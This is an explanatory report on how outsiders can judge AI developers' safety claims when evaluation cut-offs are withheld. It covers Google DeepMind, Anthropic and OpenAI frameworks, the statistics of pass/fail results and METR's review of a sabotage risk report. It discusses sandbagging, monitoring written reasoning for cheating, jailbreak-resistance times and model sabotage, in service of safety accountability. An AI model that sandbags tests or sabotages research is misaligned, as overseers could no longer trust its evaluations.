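# Assessing AI safety progress when evaluation thresholds are not published

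## What can be unpublished, and from whom

Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests that AI developers run to find out whether a model could cause mass harm, either by helping someone or by acting alone. They usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. If a developer finds that a model is too capable in one of these areas, it is supposed to add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Many large developers have published a policy, called a safety framework, that states which abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of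 them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger protections.

It is harder for an outsider to know whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The developer usually runs the main tests, chooses the passing mark and announces the conclusion, and it rarely publishes all the material behind it.

### Thresholds and cut-offs

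A capability threshold is usually a sentence describing what a model can do. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability, as METR quotes it, is that a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at that level. The higher level, "Critical", covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

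Developers use proxy tests to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a direct test would require building one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common ones. A developer can compare a new model's biology scores with those of an older model that it already judged safe to release. It can test a single skill that experts believe is a bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique. It can also simulate part of the threat by having novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

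Suppose 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. Whether that gap is "meaningful" depends on a cut-off, a measurable rule for deciding that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's sentence does not include one. The safety margin is how far a measured result falls on the safe side of the cut-off.

Cyber tests give clearer numbers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so a developer can set the cut-off at some number of solved challenges. The threshold that this cut-off represents still describes an effect outside the test, such as how much cheaper the model makes a serious attack.

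### Five things a developer can withhold

Five things lie between a test and a verdict, and a developer can publish some of them and withhold the rest. The table uses the trial with novices as its example.

| Item | In the trial with novices | What an outsider cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The laboratory tasks that the novices attempt | Whether the tasks include the steps that are hard in reality |
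| Scoring method | The time allowed, the training in using the model, the definition of success | Whether the test brought out all that the model can do |
| Cut-off | The gap between the groups that counts as too large | How close the model came |
| Result | The success rates of both groups | Whether models are getting more dangerous, and how fast |
| Decision rule | Who decides, and what happens if this test and another disagree | Whether the verdict follows from the evidence |

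The scoring method usually gets too little scrutiny. It includes elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a search engine, so weak elicitation can make a score misleading even when both the score and the cut-off are published.

### Google's cyber alert threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a well-documented case of a developer publishing a result but not the cut-off. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets "alert thresholds" well below them as early warnings. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google tests its models at regular intervals, and if a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The gap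 between the two thresholds therefore has to be at least as large as the progress Google expects between rounds, and publishing it would reveal something about that expectation to readers, including rivals.

In that card, from May 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The March version of the model had solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones ("hard" means the level of an experienced professional). Google promised more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. It gave no number for the alert threshold alongside these scores, and did not explain whether the threshold was based on the hard challenges, the total, or one of the four skills that the benchmark covers: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

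Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave much more detail about scoring. The testers gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. (The May card reported 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so presumably the model version or the number of attempts differed.) The report also discloses that in two of the 11, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and took the cautious option of counting them as solved.

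Google DeepMind did not publish the cut-off score for its alert threshold. It wrote that the new score "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", although Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed an alert threshold with a far lower score. Google had revised its framework between the two reports, and readers cannot tell whether the threshold had changed. The definition of the critical level was also reworded between May and November, from requiring a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more to "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure.

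To decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached that level, Google tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, and Google declared the level not reached after cybersecurity experts reviewed the results. Google published the result and the experts' role in the decision, but not how many challenges the model would have had to solve for the experts to decide differently. They may never have set a number.

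Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April, describes alert thresholds only in words. They "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information", so an alert threshold need not be a number. In version 2.0, which was in force when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind made a firmer-sounding commitment to define a set of evaluations with a specific alert threshold. Under version 3.1, Google may adjust a threshold if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, provided that Google judges the remaining risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Version 3.1 was still the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page in July 2026.

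Google DeepMind's card for its next model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), released in February, gave a shorter verdict. Google again reported that the model was above the cyber alert threshold and below the critical level, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party archive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests and given readers only "a quick summary". His complaint seems fair within limits. Outsiders can learn less from a repeated verdict without scores than from the 2025 reports, but those reports also left out the cut-off.

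### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has published an unusually exact definition of its capability threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, and the difficulty there lies in the evidence. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists two ways a model can meet the threshold. The model could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

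To judge whether the rate has doubled, Anthropic compares it with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

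"Double the rate" means two years of baseline progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate makes it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the phrase does not mean researchers get twice as much done, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording allowed either meaning. The July version specifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

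An outsider can therefore know precisely what Anthropic is claiming when it says that a model is below this line, but the claim is harder to check. Public benchmark scores give some indication of how fast released models are improving. However, they do not cover models still in training, and they cannot separate the effect of AI tools from that of a larger staff or computing budget. Anthropic holds the records that could separate these effects, and it reserves the right to redact proprietary technical details from the public version of its risk reports, which are its written arguments about how much risk its models pose.

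The evidence is not clear-cut for insiders either. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, it conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two competent readers with access to all of the company's files might still disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

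### When no cut-off exists

A missing number can mean that the developer is hiding a cut-off or that it never set one. From outside the two look alike.

In its summary of results for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reports "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for Critical Capability Level) for both cyberattacks and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google has an alert threshold for cyberattacks. On misalignment, the model solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting unnoticed. Google explains elsewhere in the report, but not in the summary, that research on misalignment is too young for it to attach explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

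In an earlier case, Google DeepMind answered "Likely no" on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a threshold for speeding up AI development, but stated that it had no dedicated evaluations for this yet. It argued from a related set of machine-learning tasks that a model reaching on average only 10–30% of human expert performance was unlikely to be accelerating research much. That argument is reasonable while scores are low, but it becomes unconvincing once they rise, and a cut-off then starts to matter.

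This vagueness is partly deliberate. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument that risk is low instead of a fixed test. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging". Fixed numbers are still possible. METR notes that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

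Fixing a cut-off before the test makes a developer easier to hold accountable, because it can reveal the cut-off later and others can check the verdict against it. Without one, the developer can look at the result first and then decide, perhaps in good faith, that it falls short. Outsiders should therefore ask whether a cut-off existed before the test, which a developer can answer without disclosing the number.

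### Withheld from whom

Most complaints about secrecy concern what developers withhold from the public. Developers withhold details mainly because they could help attackers or competitors, or because the law, a contract or someone's privacy forbids publication. Anthropic lists these grounds in its policy. It also now commits to disclosing each redaction in a public risk report and, where it can, briefly giving the reason, so readers can at least see where material is missing. Outsiders object that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough" for everyone, as *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues.

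A developer can also withhold evidence from an auditor or a regulator. This is more serious because nobody outside the company can then check the verdict on the public's behalf. The voluntary frameworks leave some room for this. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and it then shares evaluation results only "where appropriate" and subject to confidentiality. Under that wording, a model above an alert threshold but below the critical level would not require disclosure, though legal duties may require more. Companies can also restrict evidence internally. Anthropic promises the fully unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to its regular-clearance staff.

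In the third relation, an evaluator hides test items or a cut-off from the developer, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for the test. Google DeepMind does this internally. For some of its general safety tests, evaluators outside the model team share high-level findings with the team but withhold the prompts, to prevent the team from fitting the model to them. This secrecy makes a result more believable, provided that someone other than the developer's own staff can confirm that the items stayed hidden.

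Whether it is proper to keep a threshold secret depends on who it is kept from. A competent regulator that knows the threshold can check the developer's claims even if the public doesn't know it. If the regulator doesn't know it either, the public has only the developer's word.

### Three meanings of "improving on safety"

A developer that says its safety is improving may mean that its models have weaker dangerous capabilities, that its safeguards are stronger for a given level of capability, or that less risk remains with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's process makes this distinction by first assessing the "inherent" risk from a model's abilities, then the "residual" risk after safeguards.

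Capability, safeguards and remaining risk can move in different directions. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to do serious harm with a model. The model is able to help 100 of them, and safeguards stop 90% of those, so 10 get help. Its successor could help 300, and better safeguards stop 95%, so 15 get help. The remaining risk rose by half even though safeguards improved, because the newer model could help three times as many people. A capability threshold, published or not, applies only to the increase from 100 to 300.

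Gemini 3 Pro has much greater cyber ability than its predecessors. Google DeepMind stated that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but gave no figure for how much risk remained. The finding "critical level not reached" concerns what the model can do before any safeguards apply, so it is not evidence that the safeguards are good.

A developer's assessment of its remaining risk also depends on what it compares that risk with. Google DeepMind may take into account that other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected, so that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic commits to reporting the absolute risk left after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when that risk is significant even if it is a small share of the industry's total. Two developers could therefore both call their remaining risk acceptable when one means that it is low and the other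 means that it is no higher than other companies'.

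## What a series of pass or fail results shows when the cut-off is hidden

When a developer reports that one model after another is below a capability threshold, the series shows much less than continued safety. For models t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let s(t) be the share of dangerous tasks that model t solves in a test, and let c(t) be the cut-off that the developer applies to it. The developer announces "below threshold" if s(t) is lower than c(t), and "reached" otherwise. The public learns only whether the safety margin, m(t) = c(t) − s(t), is positive.

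A developer can announce "below threshold" for two models in a row whether the second model's dangerous abilities are weaker or stronger than the first's. Suppose the first model scores 30% against a cut-off of 50%. If the second model scores 20% against the same cut-off, its dangerous abilities are weaker and the margin has grown from 20 points to 30. If the second model scores 45% and the developer has meanwhile raised the cut-off to 55%, its dangerous abilities are much stronger and the margin has halved to 10 points.

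A pass or fail announcement carries one bit of information if readers thought both results equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If they were 95% confident of hearing "below threshold", it carries about 0.29 bits on average. A score on a test of 200 tasks has 201 possible values and could carry up to 7.7 bits.

### Three identical announcements

In an invented example, a developer has a test of 200 dangerous tasks and a secret cut-off of 50%. It tests three successive models, which solve 44, 62 and 88 of the tasks. The last column of the table shows the case where the cut-off was 40% for the first two models and the developer raised it to 50% before testing the third.

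| Model | Score | Announcement | Margin if the cut-off is always 50% | Margin if the cut-off rises from 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | Below threshold | 28 points | 18 points |
| Second | 31% | Below threshold | 19 points | 9 points |
| Third | 44% | Below threshold | 6 points | 6 points |

With a fixed cut-off, the margin shrinks from 28 points to 6 while the announcement stays the same. The score rose 13 points between the second model and the third. Another rise of that size would take a fourth model to 57%, well past the cut-off, with no warning to the public.

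The third verdict is also statistically uncertain. The 200 tasks are a sample of the dangerous things someone might ask a model to do, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.44 × 0.56 / 200, or about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 51% and includes the 50% cut-off. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 88 tasks or fewer about one time in twenty. With the same 44% score, the developer would have needed about 263 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 50%, and more if many of the tasks test the same skill, because similar tasks are not independent evidence.

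If the developer raised the cut-off, the third model passed only because of that change, since it would have failed by 4 points under the old rule. The developer may have had a good reason, such as evidence that the tasks were easier than real attacks. Outsiders could not weigh that reason, because they would not know the cut-off had changed.

### What each further fact adds

If a trusted outsider confirms that the cut-off stayed the same, without revealing it, readers can rule out the possibility that the developer loosened it. They still cannot tell whether the margin is shrinking, because every result could be a pass whether scores rise, fall or stay flat. But if the verdict changes from "below threshold" to "reached" on an unchanged test, they know that the measured score went up. A developer can give the same assurance without a trusted outsider by publishing a cryptographic commitment,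 a code that fixes the hidden number before the test and lets anyone check it later.

Reporting the margin in bands shows the trend. Suppose the developer reports whether the margin is more than 20 points, between 10 and 20, or less than 10. In the version of the example where the cut-off is fixed, the three models fall into three successive bands. With "reached", there are four possible announcements, so each conveys at most two bits. In the version where the cut-off rises, the bands would be "10 to 20", "less than 10" and "less than 10". A reader would see danger approaching but would not detect that the cut-off had changed, so the bands work best with an assurance that it is fixed.

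Developers can easily disclose sample size, and it is useful even when the score is secret. The 95% interval around a score from 200 independent tasks extends at most about 7 points on either side. With 50 tasks, it can extend 14 points. If readers know that a developer used 50 tasks and that the score was less than 10 points from the cut-off, they can tell that the verdict could easily have been the opposite.

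Outsiders can supply one of the missing facts by running a public test on every model. Suppose the three models that passed score 35%, 48% and 63% on it. If the hidden cut-off is fixed, and the public test ranks models in the same order as the hidden one, then the cut-off corresponds to more than 63% on the public scale. There is no upper limit until a model fails. If a fourth model scores 71% and the developer announces "reached", the cut-off must lie between the highest pass and the lowest failure, here 63% and 71%. Any later model that scores within this range narrows it.

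The bracket also lets outsiders detect a change. If the developer later declares a model with a public score of 75% "below threshold", something has changed. The developer may have raised the cut-off, or it may have trained the model on tasks that resemble the public test, which would make the public score a poor guide to the hidden one. Readers cannot tell which without more evidence, but they can ask the developer a specific question. The method needs at least one failure. In the version of the example where the cut-off rises, there is none, because the third model would have failed under the old cut-off but passed under the new one.

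In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High threshold for cyberattacks and not at Critical. *Path to Astra* records that on 1 September OpenAI designated a newer model, Astra, as its first to reach Critical. If OpenAI applied the same rule to both models, the cut-off it used for Critical lies between the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and those of Astra. The two models' scores on any public cyber test can put numbers on that range.

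In the same August post, OpenAI gave a third kind of verdict for Astra, saying, based on preliminary tests, that it "cannot rule out" that the model was at the Critical level. Readers learned from this that the margin was small or negative, which they could not have learned from "below threshold" or "reached".

### When the score itself is wrong

So far the score in the example has been correct apart from sampling error. But a developer can change the test between models, which changes the score. Suppose that, of the 200 tasks, the developer replaces 40 that the third model can solve with 40 harder ones that it cannot. The model now solves 48 tasks instead of 88, and its score falls from 44% to 24% although the model is the same. Developers have reasons to replace tasks, since the easy ones become too easy for newer models. The remedy is to run at least one older model on the new version,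 so that the two series overlap.

Anthropic disclosed a change of this kind in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its safety policy. It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's ability to act alone. Anthropic believed the new tasks measured the same thing better, but admitted that one reading of the policy would have required it to amend the text as well.

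In the same review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking the gaps systematically.

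If the testers miss a constant share of a model's ability each time, the trend is still reliable, although every margin looks larger than it is. If their effort varies, the trend is unreliable too, because a rushed test of a new model can hide a real increase in its abilities and a more thorough test can create an apparent one. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted to improve the elicitation, and it responded by lengthening the interval to six months. The longer interval probably makes each result better, but it leaves more time between results.

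Anthropic also conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the "6x scaling buffer" mentioned in its policy, a safety margin defined by how far a model could be scaled up. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so even the company had only rough predictions to rely on.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better techniques after release. On that view, "below threshold" means that the testers did not get the model to reach the threshold with the methods available at the time.

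A model can also score low because it recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in ways that differ significantly from how it performs under real conditions. In the example, suppose the third model deliberately fails one in eight of the tasks it could do. Its true ability is then slightly over 50%, so it has reached the cut-off despite scoring 44%. If each generation of models is better at recognising tests than the last, measured scores can stay flat or fall while abilities rise.

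If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or, if that fails, to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. Testers must notice the sandbagging before they can do either. They can look for it in the model's written reasoning, but this works only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says of cheating in general that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out.

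### Verdicts that do not follow from a score

The equation at the start of this section assumes that the developer compares a number with a cut-off and announces the outcome. OpenAI's framework is looser. For its automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance on "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework does not give their values. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may clear it without further work. If a model exceeds them, the committee can call for a "deep dive" with human experts or outside testers, and the final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

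An outsider who learned the indicative thresholds would therefore still be unable to predict every verdict. A committee that knows a test was flawed should take that into account, but as a result, two models with the same score could receive different verdicts under an unchanged cut-off.

Anthropic's November 2026 announcements about automated AI research fit the equation even less well. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two company documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its investor prospectus, it wrote that it had determined that "we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current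 models.

As Zinner argues, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who followed only the system cards would have recorded another pass in the week the company announced a crossing. The February 2026 verdict that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold is not directly comparable with either statement, because Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold.

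### How OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their criteria

The two companies revise their criteria often, mostly in public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth since February 2026. Any series of pass or fail results that covers more than a few months is likely to span at least one revision.

OpenAI made a large change to its safety framework in April 2025. The original framework graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the earlier rule was to release nothing above medium risk. The revised framework keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI explained that the two lower levels had played no operational part in its work. It may now release a model that reaches High, provided that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk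 of severe harm.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but argues that the four levels were useful because they gave people a scale for judging how dangerous a model was. This supports reporting a model's distance from the threshold in bands. A move from Low to Medium showed the public that a model had come closer to High. Under the revised framework, the same model would be reported only as below High both times. The objection is compatible with OpenAI's reason for the change, because a level that triggers no action inside a company can still be the only public sign of how close a model is to the threshold.

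OpenAI also changed which risks it tests for. It removed persuasion, the use of models to manipulate people on a large scale, from the framework because the harms did not fit its definition of severe harm. That definition requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. A model cannot fail a test in a category that the developer has stopped tracking, so a full set of passes after April 2025 covers fewer risks than one from before. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers.

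According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may also adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promises to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. The public acknowledgement is the useful part for outsiders, because they should then learn when OpenAI changes its criterion for this reason.

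A second critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI did not specify the level of assurance its safeguards must reach, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. The reviewer also worries about where the thresholds lie, especially the one for cyberattacks, the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

Within a year that trigger was in dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cyberattacks, and in February 2026 safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to apply the misalignment safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods),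 which the model had not demonstrated. The critics seem to have the better reading, because that phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, while the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. This is a problem for anyone who relies on verdicts, since the parties disagreed about what had to follow from this one even though it was public and undisputed.

Anthropic's May 2025 revision changed the standard for safeguards. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed certain thresholds needed the third level, ASL-3, which included security against theft of the model's weights. The policy already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders,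 and described the revision as minor. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic's edit changed only a footnote, but it made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet. Employees with access to the weights are one of the more obvious ways the weights could leave the company, and the change came just before Anthropic had to declare that it met the standard. The edit may have corrected a requirement that no company could have satisfied, or Anthropic might otherwise have had to delay a release. The public record doesn't show which, but because Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy, readers could see that "meets ASL-3" meant something narrower after 14 May than before.

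Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) was a complete rewrite. The original policy relied on if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeded a given ability triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that thresholds fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. Such precautions affect the bracketing method, because the lowest "failure" in a series may be a model that the developer merely could not show was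 below the cut-off.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite. Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

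Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it describes as goals "rather than being hard commitments".

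Anthropic's reasoning about ambiguity is persuasive, and its admission that a fixed line did not work as planned is more informative than another confident verdict would have been. But the company now commits itself to less when it says it has "reached" a threshold. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, outsiders could not infer from that word alone that a specified set of new safeguards was in place. Some readers had pressed for clarity soon after the rewrite, and Anthropic responded in April 2026 by adding that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. The addition does not commit the company to pausing.

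Later revisions have been smaller but can still alter a verdict. Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout weapon development. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that greatly helps a competent team without replacing a world-leading specialist could have met the old description and would not meet the new one. Verdicts on this threshold from before and after the change are therefore based on slightly different criteria.

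OpenAI's framework is changing as well. The 2025 version left the safeguards for Critical models undefined and required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate ones. OpenAI defined them in 2026, when it already had such a model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training, stricter isolation of its research systems and wider monitoring, and said the company would "evolve" the framework to bring these measures together.

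### Measuring safeguards without a threshold

Some measurements are informative without a cut-off. One is the time skilled testers need to defeat a model's safeguards. If testers of similar skill attack two models under the same conditions and take longer to break the second, the second has stronger safeguards against that kind of attack. Because the result is a number, readers can see the size of a change as well as its direction.

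The best-known figure of this kind comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report compares how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. The later model took 40 times as long.

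This is real evidence of progress from a tester independent of the developers, but it is narrow. The fortyfold figure compares two models in one category of misuse, so it is not an industry average. The Institute reports increases only for certain models and kinds of request, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies.

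It also does not measure the remaining risk. In the same report, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Safeguards against biological misuse and abilities in cyberattacks are different things, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. But the two figures show that both kinds of change can be reported as plain numbers, without a threshold.

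Readers should check a series of break-in times for several weaknesses. Testers gain skill and better tools over time, so a later model may face a stronger attack than an earlier one did. If so, a constant break-in time would conceal an improvement in the safeguards. If testers give up after a fixed number of hours, the result shows only that the safeguards lasted at least that long. Hours of expert time also become a poor proxy for the cost of an attack once attackers can have software do the searching.

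Anthropic has been building such software for its own tests. In February 2026 it set a public goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties that it ran on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but it had published the standard eight months earlier, so in this case readers can compare the verdict with a criterion fixed in advance. The result measures the strength of the attack and by itself shows little about the strength of the safeguards. Readers could learn more about the safeguards if Anthropic ran the same system against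 successive models and published how much it found each time.

OpenAI has recently begun to publish a continuous measure of capability. *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 2026) proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as a basis for shared thresholds, to be used alongside other evaluations. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the log-perplexities that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

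An outsider can use these numbers to see how far OpenAI's models have moved and how far they are from a stated point of concern, which a list of pass or fail results would not show. Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the measure. Developers use different data, so their values are not comparable, and a model that reasons at length before answering becomes more capable without any fall in its perplexity. OpenAI also computed the values on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement on the same data, and readers still have to trust OpenAI's figures.

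## Outside reviewers who read the unredacted evidence

In a confidential review, a developer shows evidence it does not want to publish to an outsider, who promises to keep it secret and publishes a conclusion. The reviewer can base that conclusion on passages the public cannot read and on answers from the people who wrote them.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research inside an AI company. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR broadly agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after a process that took about ten weeks and led to changes in Anthropic's report.

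### What Anthropic showed METR

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full text of a draft, with the planned redactions marked. It also supplied a critique of the draft by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier behavioural tests of the models, and the internal evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and had Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4.

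METR, an outside reviewer, saw the evidence behind the "not reached" verdict on the autonomy threshold. However, its published ratings cover the claims in the sabotage report, which do not include that verdict. METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. This is consistent with the verdict, but METR did not write that it would have reached the same one.

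METR had some evidence of its own, because it had already measured the length of software tasks that various Claude models could complete. Its job in the review was to judge Anthropic's argument, which is narrower than assessing the risk from scratch.

### The assurance checklist

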